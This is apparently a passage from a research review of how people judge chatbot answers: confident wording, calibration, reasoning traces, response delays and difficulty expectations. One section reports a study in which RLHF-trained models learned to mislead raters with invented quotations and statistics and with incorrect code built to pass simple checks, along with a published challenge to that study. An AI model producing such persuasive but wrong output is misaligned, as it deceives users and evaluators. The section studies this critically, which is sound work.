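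Developers can also train on Arena's data. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model that differed only in how much of the training data came from Arena, then compared each with a small Llama model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the version with 30% won 42.7%, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Training on more Arena data therefore more than doubled the win rate on Arena-like prompts, while factual knowledge stayed the same or declined slightly.

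LMArena answers that a language model, not a person, judged those comparisons, so the experiment can't show what would happen in real votes. The objection is fair, although ArenaHard's rankings agree very closely with Arena's (98.6%, according to Singh and colleagues). That agreement comes from comparing existing models, and a model trained specifically on this kind of prompt could well score better with the automated judge than with people. Better results on ArenaHard may also partly reflect real progress on the difficult requests that Arena's users make, which a multiple-choice test would not measure.

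## Confident wording and answers that only look right

Arena's voters choose between two answers, while many other evaluations ask raters whether a single answer is correct. A confident tone can still sway raters in the second task, though it seems to leave less room for taste, because those who don't know the answer and have little time to check it have few other things to go on. To measure how often raters judge incorrectly, an evaluator needs an *answer key*, a set of verified correct answers against which both the system and its human raters can be scored. The evaluator can then calculate the raters' *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong answers that they accept as correct.

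### Assertive answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early test of how tone affects error counts. They had several language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under different style instructions. One instruction asked for a cautious and uncertain response, as if the model were unfamiliar with the topic, and another asked for an authoritative and persuasive one. Two more asked for simple words suited to a child or for complex, technical language. Crowdworkers who never saw the instructions then marked which kinds of error each answer contained.

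The instructions could also change how many mistakes the models really made. The researchers therefore checked 300 answers themselves for each kind of error and treated their own verdicts as the expert ones. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error:

| Style requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
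| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers counted more than half as many factual errors as the researchers did in the cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in the assertive ones. The crowdworkers counted more errors in the cautious answers than in the assertive ones, while the researchers counted twice as many in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones. Someone who used the crowdworkers' counts to choose between a cautious system and an assertive one would therefore have picked the assertive one.

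That reversal rests on few answers. The 300 answers were divided among five styles, leaving about 60 per style, and fewer after the researchers excluded refusals. Their figures of 12.5% and 24.6% therefore correspond to roughly 6 and 14 answers, too few to be sure that the assertive answers were less accurate. It is much clearer that the crowdworkers overlooked most of the errors in the assertive answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing, so their judgments are not a neutral standard. Besides differing in tone, the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

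Hosking and colleagues had expected complex language to impress raters too, but the crowdworkers' counts of factual errors barely changed with it.

The instructions told the crowdworkers to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. But the researchers paid £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay came to over £13 an hour, so a typical rater must have spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error, which left little time to look things up.

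Raters also had trouble judging accuracy separately from other qualities. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different request. These answers were irrelevant but no more likely to be false, but the crowdworkers marked more factual errors in them, much as the students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment disliked the accent of a cold instructor. When other raters gave the answers a single quality score, refusals lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

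*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes similar confusion among evaluators of anonymised chatbots, who often mixed up correctness, relevance, bias, consistency and grounding in evidence. Checking answers became a burden over three rounds, and as the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and let well-formed but wrong answers pass. Both the tasks and the rating forms changed each round, though, so it is hard to tell whether denser tasks, different forms or fatigue made the evaluators less careful.

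### Calibration and discrimination

A rater can estimate the probability that an answer is right instead of marking it right or wrong. A rater has good *calibration* if these probabilities match how often the answers are correct, so that about 70% of the answers rated at 70% are right. A rater has good *discrimination* if they give right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones.

Suppose three people rate ten chatbot answers about medicine doses, of which five are right and five are wrong:

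| Rater | Confidence in the right answers | Confidence in the wrong answers | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 90% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Cleo | 95% | 85% | 0.45 | 1.0 |

The calibration error in the table is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To calculate it, an analyst sorts the ratings into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more ratings:

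$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of ratings in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number. All of Ben's ratings fall into one bin with a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.5, so his error is 0.40. Cleo's gap is 0.05 for the answers she rated at 95%, which were all correct, and 0.85 for the others, which were all wrong, so her error is the average, 0.45.

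The *area under the curve* (AUC) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Although Ana is perfectly calibrated, her ratings don't help identify her wrong answers. Cleo is badly overconfident, but discarding her lower-rated answers would remove all of her wrong answers and none of her right ones.

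### The gap between user confidence and model confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used both measures to compare users with the models. A language model calculates a probability for each word or symbol it might produce next, so on a multiple-choice question researchers can read off the probabilities it gives to A, B, C and D. Steyvers and colleagues call the probability of the chosen answer *model confidence*. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability of "true". Users normally see only the text, not these probabilities.

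In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, older models from OpenAI and Google, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o-mini answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, and the models got between 50% and 63% of them right.

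Model confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. Participants' estimates did little better than chance, at about 0.59 to 0.60. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a multiple-choice topic showed no clear advantage over those who didn't.

The participants were also much worse calibrated than the models on the multiple-choice questions. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.264 for GPT-3.5 and 0.291 for PaLM 2, compared with 0.104 and 0.154 for the models' own confidence. This was mostly because participants trusted the answers too much. On the trivia questions this *calibration gap* was small, with an ECE of 0.165 for participants and 0.141 for model confidence. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people consistently overestimate these models, but the multiple-choice results support this much more strongly than the trivia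 results.

The choice of questions might also have made people look overconfident. GPT-4o-mini answered 85% of a larger trivia sample correctly, but only 63% of the questions in the experiment. Someone with a realistic idea of its usual accuracy would therefore have overestimated its accuracy in the experiment. The choice of questions can't explain the whole gap, because PaLM 2 did about as well on the selected questions (50%) as on all of MMLU (51%), and its users had the largest calibration error.

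### Longer explanations

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations shown to 179 new participants. They instructed the models to describe themselves as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer. Explanations at each confidence level came in three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34 words. The shortest had about nine words and gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

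With all three models, people trusted the answers more when the wording was more confident. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement. The Bayes factor for long against short explanations was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as probable if length affected trust as if it did not. For short explanations against bare statements, it was over 100.

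Long explanations raised these readers' confidence in right and wrong answers alike. The added trust could be reasonable if readers could tell a good argument from a bad one, but these readers mostly couldn't. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 favours no difference between the two. The models wrote these explanations after choosing an answer, unlike the step-by-step reasoning that some systems display while they work.

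Steyvers and colleagues provide better evidence about length than Arena's votes do, because they varied the length of the explanation while keeping the question and the model's answer the same, and compared people's confidence with whether that answer was correct.

### Wording matched to model confidence

Since people respond to expressions of doubt, a system could help them by using doubtful wording when its answer is likely to be wrong. To estimate the benefit, Steyvers and colleagues devised a rule that matched the wording to the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, the rule selected "not sure" when confidence was below 0.65, "somewhat sure" when it was between 0.65 and 0.75, and "sure" when it was above 0.75. The researchers then kept only the ratings from the second experiment where the participant happened to have seen the wording the rule would have selected.

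| Model | Measure | Model confidence | Users, default explanations | Users, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o-mini | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Matched wording improved both measures for all three models, lowering ECE and raising AUC. On the trivia questions, users ended up better calibrated than the model confidence itself. In lens model terms, readers could keep using the same cue in the same way, but the cue had become more informative, which raises $R_e$.

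However, the matching was simulated, and nobody in the experiment used a system that worked this way. The researchers also chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the same data, which tends to overstate the improvement. For GPT-3.5, the average over all the thresholds they tried was an ECE of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649, so roughly half of the improvement remained. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their default explanations in a more or less confident tone, and matching the tone to model confidence helped by a similar amount.

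In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39%. Matched wording helped them judge the model's answers but did not make their own more accurate, presumably because learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell a reader which one is right. Such a warning would be more useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask an expert.

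All three models are several generations old, and newer systems make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so we shouldn't expect exactly the same gaps with them. Readers' difficulty in judging answers is less likely to have changed, because someone who can't solve a physics problem still has little to go on besides the explanation.

### Training on human approval

Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses about why the models' explanations sounded so sure if their internal probabilities were fairly informative. A model that has already produced an answer may continue with the text most likely to follow it, which is a confident justification. The other possible cause is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common method of training chatbots. In RLHF, people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict their verdicts, and the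 developers train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters favour confident answers, the first model is trained to give them.

Hosking and colleagues found some early signs of this. Assertiveness and rated quality were strongly correlated in their data (0.68), although better answers may just seem more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of rated quality. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two models differed in many other ways and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

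In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) directly tested the effect of RLHF by having people judge the same model's answers before and after this training. They used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, the model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picks one of two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice. In APPS, it writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes all of its tests (34 on average).

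For QuALITY, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For APPS, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in its set.

The raters were well suited to the work. For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For APPS, they hired 10 computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Raters didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

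RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it raised the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points. The false acceptance rate rose much more:

| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| QuALITY, Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

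In their abstract, Wen and colleagues give the rises as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, all three rates rose by between 50% and 62%. To keep the comparison fair, they calculated the rates only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 for each row.

The raters used their full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after the training, and they spent slightly longer on the APPS programs from after it (558 seconds against 540), so the result was not due to less effort. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the raters, depending on the setting, so it was not due to a few gullible people either. When the reward came from judgments of arguments, the raters misjudged 58.5% of the answers overall, which is worse than chance.

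Many of the changes that misled the raters affected more than tone. Before the training, the QuALITY model often argued for one answer and then drifted to the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. Afterwards, it kept to one side and invented more convincing quotations and statistics. On APPS, the trained model wrote incorrect programs that were harder to read and that passed the kind of simple test a person would think of. One program passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. Before the training, the model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the rater's first test.

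### A challenge to the training experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of this result came from faults in the setup more than from RLHF as developers normally practise it. They examined the code and found that the training had cut the QuALITY passages to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough to answer the questions. The reward models were not given the passage at all. The model therefore usually lacked the information to find the right answer, and its answers could not be checked against the text, so there was little to reward except a persuasive argument.

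Chandna and colleagues then reran the Arena votes setting, one of the three, with full passages for both models. They also used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full text accounts for most of the gain.

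Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters often lack the time to check a long source. That is a fair description of many raters, but their paper presents the training as standard practice and doesn't mention that the text was cut. A developer who noticed that a model could see only a tenth of the text would normally fix it. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what happens when the model and its reward both lack the information needed to identify the correct answer, but weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

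The programming result is less affected, but the training setup cut off about a third of the APPS problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this task. They accept the general point that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

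Neither side has measured whether wrong answers become more convincing when the training works properly, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings. Wrong answers could become more convincing even if accuracy rises. Suppose that raters accepted wrong answers from the repaired model at the same rate as in the original experiment, 70.2%. Since 28% of its answers are wrong, about 20% of all its answers would be wrong but accepted. Before the training, with 51% wrong and a false acceptance rate of 46.7%, that share would have been 24%. The model would then mislead people less often overall, but people would be less likely to notice when an answer was wrong.

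## Displayed reasoning and waiting time

The models in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues chose an answer and then explained it. Newer *reasoning models* write a long series of steps before answering, and chatbots often show users some of this text as it appears. A reader could in principle follow the steps and spot a mistake, which would make the text better evidence than a justification written afterwards. Generating the text also makes users wait longer, which can affect their opinion of the answer too.

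### What users see when a model shows its reasoning

The working text, or *reasoning trace*, usually reads like someone thinking aloud. The model restates the question, makes a plan, expresses doubt about it and tries another approach. Models that write such text answer more accurately, so the trace contributes to the result. But a trace can improve the answer without being clear to a person, and many chatbots display a shortened or rewritten version instead of the original.

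Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared how useful different reasoning traces are for training with how readable they are. They trained four small language models on questions about events that overlap in time, pairing the correct answers with one of several kinds of trace. Three of the four models were most accurate after training on raw traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The researchers also asked 25 people to rate each kind of trace on five-point scales. The raw traces scored 3.46 for how easy each step was to follow, compared with 4.54 for summaries of them and 4.84 for short correct derivations written by a program. Readers also found the raw traces the most mentally demanding. The program's derivations were the easiest to follow but among the least useful for training.

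Clear reasoning is therefore not always the most helpful to a model. But these ratings only measure how clear the text seemed, and readers can feel that they follow a text while misunderstanding how the model used it.

### How well readers identify the steps that mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested for this misunderstanding. To find out which sentences of a trace influenced a later one, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept all the others and had the model write the later sentence again. The model always chose its most probable next word, so random variation could not change the result. Another language model then rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. The researchers took a rating of 2 or less to mean that the deleted sentence had influenced the later one and a rating of 8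 or more to mean that it had not, and they left out the cases in between.

The study used 30 traces in which DeepSeek-R1 and another open model, Qwen-3, solved grade-school maths problems. For each of 50 questions, 80 native English speakers with university degrees saw a trace with four marked sentences and picked the one they thought had influenced a later sentence. As a hint, they also saw how the later sentence would have begun without the influential one.

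The readers averaged 29.0% correct, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best reader reached 48%. Readers who spent longer on a question did no better, and neither did those with a technical background.

In one problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model later writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" led the model to write something else instead, but deleting an earlier sentence that mentions the 60 metres made no real difference, although a reader would naturally connect that sentence to the later one.

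This example also shows that a deletion test misses any sentence whose content appears elsewhere, even if the model used it. The problem states the distance, so the model could still find it there after the deletion. The low scores show that readers can't tell which sentence would change the model's next one if it were missing, though they may still be able to check the arithmetic. But to read a trace as an account of how the model reached its answer, they need to know which steps led to which.

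Readers often agreed on the wrong sentence. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of them chose the same one, but Levy and colleagues report that this choice was correct only 40% of the time (42% in their abstract), or on about ten questions, compared with about six from guessing. Readers did better with DeepSeek-R1's traces (37.8%) than with Qwen-3's (20.9%), so the difficulty depends on the model, and other models or harder problems could give different results.

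### Agreement with an AI that knows less

People may still find a trace persuasive when they misread how it works. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this in a task where people had good reason to overrule the AI. Their 752 online participants played hiring managers. A statistical formula used scores for education, experience and personality fit to determine who should be hired, and gave personality fit the most weight. Participants could learn from ten past decisions and earned money for each correct decision they made. For every candidate, they first decided alone, then saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and decided again.

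In the first 20 rounds, the participants and the AI both saw only education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not. One group saw the AI's recommendations without reasoning, after a spinner labelled "AI is thinking". The others saw either brief or extensive reasoning.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with AI, same information | Agreement with AI, extra knowledge | Accuracy gain from extra knowledge, in points |
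|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 |

When participants knew something the AI didn't, brief reasoning raised their agreement with the AI by 4 percentage points. Extensive reasoning added only another 0.4 points, although in the researchers' example it ran to roughly 180 words, against 60 for the brief version. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised confidence, but their long explanations were only about as long as that brief version or somewhat longer. Perhaps extra length stops mattering once a reader has seen one complete argument.

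The same example shows how such an argument can sound convincing and still mislead. Gemini recommends against a candidate with an education score of 1 and an experience score of 3, because the company had rejected someone with the same experience score and an education score of 4. But Gemini had no access to the rejected applicant's personality score, which may have been the reason for the rejection. The ten past decisions also include a successful applicant with scores of 4 for education and 2 for experience, and an unsuccessful one with 4 for both.

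The accuracy figures are harder to interpret than the agreement figures. Each gain is the difference in accuracy between the first 20 rounds and the next 20, so it shrinks if the reasoning lowers accuracy in the later rounds or raises it in the earlier ones. Chen, Gao and Liang report that the reasoning helped modestly in the first rounds, when the AI was the better judge. The drop in the gain from 18.2 to 15.0 points therefore probably overstates the harm in the later rounds.

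Participants also saw a polished text rather than Gemini's raw reasoning. For the extensive version, the researchers had a model write three reasons supporting the final decision. For the brief version, they ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide". Many chatbots show similar summaries, but a raw trace that included expressions of doubt might have made people more cautious.

### Missed errors and confident wording

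Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked 800 people to look for mistakes in a model's reasoning, which the hiring managers did not have to do. Each person saw a picture with a short social situation and the model's step-by-step reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was acceptable. In some versions, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They also varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in some versions and "definitely" and "without doubt" in others.

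Participants noticed an error in 69.0% of the texts with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the texts that had none. Some participants may have considered the missing step too obvious to mention. But missing steps, the errors participants overlooked most, were also the most common errors in the reasoning the researchers examined from six current models.

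Participants reported errors in 50.4% of texts with cautious wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Their agreement with the verdict and trust in the system hardly changed.

The researchers describe these percentages as averages over the three kinds of error, but the detection rates for those kinds average 58%, well above any of the tone figures. The tone figures therefore probably include the texts without errors. If so, part of the drop could come from fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. Still, the drop was largest for texts with a missing step, so confident wording probably did hide some real errors.

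People who overlooked an error trusted the system about as much as people who read flawless reasoning (3.12 versus 3.23 on a seven-point scale). Those who reported the error rated their trust at 1.99.

### A rationale that did not make the AI seem smarter

Showing reasons doesn't always improve people's opinion of a system. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 270 American Reddit users look at a post about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant beside it. The assistant either just summarised the post or also tagged its topics and checked its facts. For about half the participants, a panel headed "Why this analysis" briefly explained the output.

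Three quarters of the people who had this panel noticed an explanation, but the panel had almost no effect on how intelligent they thought the assistant was (β = −0.018, p = 0.77). A rough calculation from these numbers gives a 95% interval of about −0.28 to 0.21 standard deviations, so the experiment rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

Several differences could explain why reasoning mattered in the hiring experiment but not here. Mao and colleagues asked for ratings, whereas Chen, Gao and Liang observed decisions. Ratings and decisions can differ. For example, confident wording changed how often people reported errors but not how much they said they trusted the system. The hiring managers also had to accept or reject each recommendation, and the reasoning gave them arguments for accepting it. The Reddit users made no such decision, and they could compare the summary with the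 post themselves.

The hiring managers also had to wait while the reasoning appeared word by word, so it was harder to ignore than a panel beside a post. Each of them made 40 final decisions with the AI's advice, which makes a small effect easier to detect than one set of ratings does. Having the hiring managers rate the AI's intelligence as well would show whether reasoning can change people's decisions without changing their stated opinion.

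### Delay as effort or as poor performance

People may take a delay as a sign that the system is working hard on the answer, or that it is struggling with something that should be easy. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites earlier evidence for both interpretations. Kruger and colleagues (2004) found that people rated a poem or painting more highly when they believed it had taken longer to make. But Efendić and colleagues (2020) found that people considered slow predictions from algorithms less accurate, because they expect prediction to be easy for a machine.

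Ordinary use can't show how delay alone affects people's judgments, because reasoning models are often both slow and capable, and long answers take longer to write. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, therefore varied only the delay. Each of their 240 participants used OpenAI's GPT-4o for three writing or advice tasks, with a fixed wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of every response. The text then appeared at the same speed for everyone.

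Participants rated answers that arrived after 2 seconds as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than those that arrived after 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). They rated answers as most useful after 9 seconds (6.44, compared with 6.19 after 2 seconds), but this difference is smaller and could be due to chance, because the researchers tested seven such ratings. Delay had no clear effect on trust or on how people used the system.

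Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, 14% suspected a technical problem, and 45% said it made little or no difference to them. Suspicion of a technical problem was most common after the longest waits and in advice tasks.

In spoken conversation, delay had the opposite effect. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people talk to nine virtual characters, such as a shop clerk and a hotel receptionist, who answered after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. When a character just stood there during the pause, people rated it as less competent and had a worse impression of it after 6.5 seconds than after 1.5. When it touched its chin or said "Hmm, let's see", people felt the answer came sooner but did not rate the character as significantly more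 competent.

To rate competence, people judged whether the character was "reliable, competent, and interactive", so some may have rated a slow character lower only because it was less interactive.

### Instant answers in blind votes

Votes on compar:IA, the French chatbot-voting website discussed earlier, show how people judge answers that arrive with almost no delay. From March 2026, the site stored some answers to save money. When someone repeated a recent opening prompt, the site randomly either had the model write a new answer or replayed a stored answer from the same model. A new answer appeared gradually and typically took 4.3 seconds, while a stored one typically filled its side of the screen in 0.3 seconds.

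Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (standard error 4.4). This is far more than the roughly 6 points that one standard deviation of extra length added on Arena. The drop was larger for long answers (48 points) than for short ones (19 points).

The result held even when the wording was identical. The same 265 stored texts won 57% of the time when they appeared gradually and 29% when they were replayed all at once. Voters also called the replayed texts incomplete, superficial or incorrect more often, so they blamed the content for a reaction that had another cause.

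Part of the penalty came from the contrast with an answer still appearing on the other side of the screen. But even when both answers were replays, each received fewer thumbs-up than new answers did. The estimate is based on 1,005 votes, and ten popular prompts account for 62% of the answers the site could have replayed, so the penalty may be a different size for more varied questions.

Voters may have seen the gradual text as evidence of work. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe an experiment by Buell and Norton (2011) in which people valued a travel website more when it displayed its search while they waited, but a longer wait did not make them value it more. Or voters may have found gradual text easier to read and skimmed blocks that appeared all at once. We can't tell from the votes which explanation is right.

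Once text was appearing gradually, extra time brought no detectable advantage. Heavy traffic sometimes slowed the answers on compar:IA, and the researchers could rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points each time the wait doubled. However, compar:IA shows nothing until both models have begun to answer, so a late start by one delays both. The votes therefore can't be used to test whether people give credit for a pause before the first word. That is the only delay Tan and colleagues varied, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the thoughtfulness ratings they collected.

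Votes also don't measure all the drawbacks of waiting. When the first exchange took twice as long, the share of visitors who asked another question fell by 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 22%. If both systems are slow, people may leave without either system losing a vote.

### When each interpretation is more likely

How people interpret a delay depends on more than its length. A 9-second delay made written answers seem more thoughtful, while a 6.5-second delay made spoken agents seem less competent. In conversation, people expect a reply within about a second, and a silence of more than four seconds can feel like a breakdown. In a text chat, people can more easily interpret a pause before a slogan or career advice as thinking.

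Being able to compare delays probably matters as well. Each participant in the text experiment experienced only one delay, so nobody had a faster version for comparison. In the spoken experiment, each participant met both fast and slow characters, and 61% named one of the slowest as their least favorite. People are therefore most likely to interpret delay as effort when the task seems to need thought and they have no faster system to compare, and as poor performance when they expect an immediate reply or have just received one elsewhere.

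These conditions are inferred from experiments that differed in many ways at once. Tan and colleagues compared writing tasks with advice tasks and found no clear difference in the effect of delay, but both kinds of task could plausibly require thought. A simple factual question would better test whether people rate a system lower for a long wait.

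## Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

People's reaction to a wrong answer depends on how hard the question seems. Few would think much less of a chatbot for getting a difficult integral wrong. But when ChatGPT miscounted the r's in "strawberry", the mistake seemed to cast doubt on everything else it could do. *Human-difficulty projection* means expecting an AI system to find hard what people find hard and easy what people find easy. The expectation comes from experience with people, for whom it is mostly correct.

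### Why an easy mistake reveals more about a person

People's abilities tend to go together. Someone who can solve quadratic equations can almost always work out a quarter of 20, because they learned the simpler skill on the way to the harder one. So a person who can't work out a quarter of 20 is probably weak at maths in general, while one who only fails at quadratic equations may just be average.

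An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a test is half easy and half hard questions, by human standards, and anyone who takes it is either strong or weak. Strong people and strong AI systems both fail 20% of the test, and weak ones fail 50%. The only difference is where the failures fall:

| | Easy questions failed | Hard questions failed | All questions failed |
|---|---|---|---|
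| Strong person | 1% | 39% | 20% |
| Weak person | 15% | 85% | 50% |
| Strong system | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Weak system | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a single failure on the odds that the test-taker is strong:

$$\frac{P(\text{strong}\mid\text{failure})}{P(\text{weak}\mid\text{failure})} = \frac{P(\text{strong})}{P(\text{weak})}\times\frac{P(\text{failure}\mid\text{strong})}{P(\text{failure}\mid\text{weak})}$$

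Suppose an observer is 80% sure that a test-taker is strong (odds of 4 to 1), then sees the test-taker miss one easy question. For a person, the odds become 4 × 1/15, or 0.27, so the probability of being strong falls to 21%. For a system, they become 4 × 20/50, or 1.6, so the probability falls only to 62%. An observer who applies the human numbers to the system will wrongly conclude that it is probably weak.

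The same habit can also make a system look too good. If the observer starts out 20% sure and sees a correct answer to a hard question, the probability rises to 50% for a person but only to 29% for a system.

### What people expected of ChatGPT in mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people make this mistake. They collected 414 multiple-choice questions, from fourth-grade to high-school level, from TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science. They gave the questions to adults online, with about 42 answers per question on average, and measured each question's difficulty for humans by the share who answered it incorrectly. They then gave every question to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5.

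ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the adults. But it failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, including those that nearly all the adults could answer. How hard people found a question explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results.

Another 911 participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered particular questions correctly, and earned more for accurate estimates. Their average estimate, 80%, was almost exactly right, but they expected about 90% on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, which overrated ChatGPT on easy questions and underrated it on hard ones. A separate group of 222 people estimated a randomly chosen person's results and expected a drop about twice as steep. Part of that difference probably reflects a belief that machines are good at maths, since the most optimistic tenth of the 222 expected about the same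 drop as the ChatGPT group did.

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested how one result changes expectations. Participants estimated ChatGPT's chance on a hard question, saw its answer to a different question, and estimated again. A success raised their estimate more when the question was hard, and a failure lowered it more when the question was easy. For ChatGPT, the difficulty of the question carried practically no information, so these differences were unwarranted. Their regression implies that a success on one of the hardest questions raised the estimate about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest, while a failure on one of the easiest lowered it only about 5 points more than a failure on one of the hardest. Successes on hard questions distorted estimates more than failures on easy ones in this experiment, which may be because the question participants were predicting was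 also hard, making a success on a hard question look more relevant.

### Whether feedback corrects the expectation

People who use an AI system regularly see many of its results, and might learn from them what it does well and badly. In a second experiment, participants therefore decided 60 times whether to assign a maths question to an AI or to a randomly chosen person, and learned after each decision whether the one they chose had answered correctly. People scored 78% on the easy half of the questions and 23% on the hard half, while the AI scored 66% on both. At the end, participants chose who would answer ten more questions of each kind. The best choice was to give the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI.

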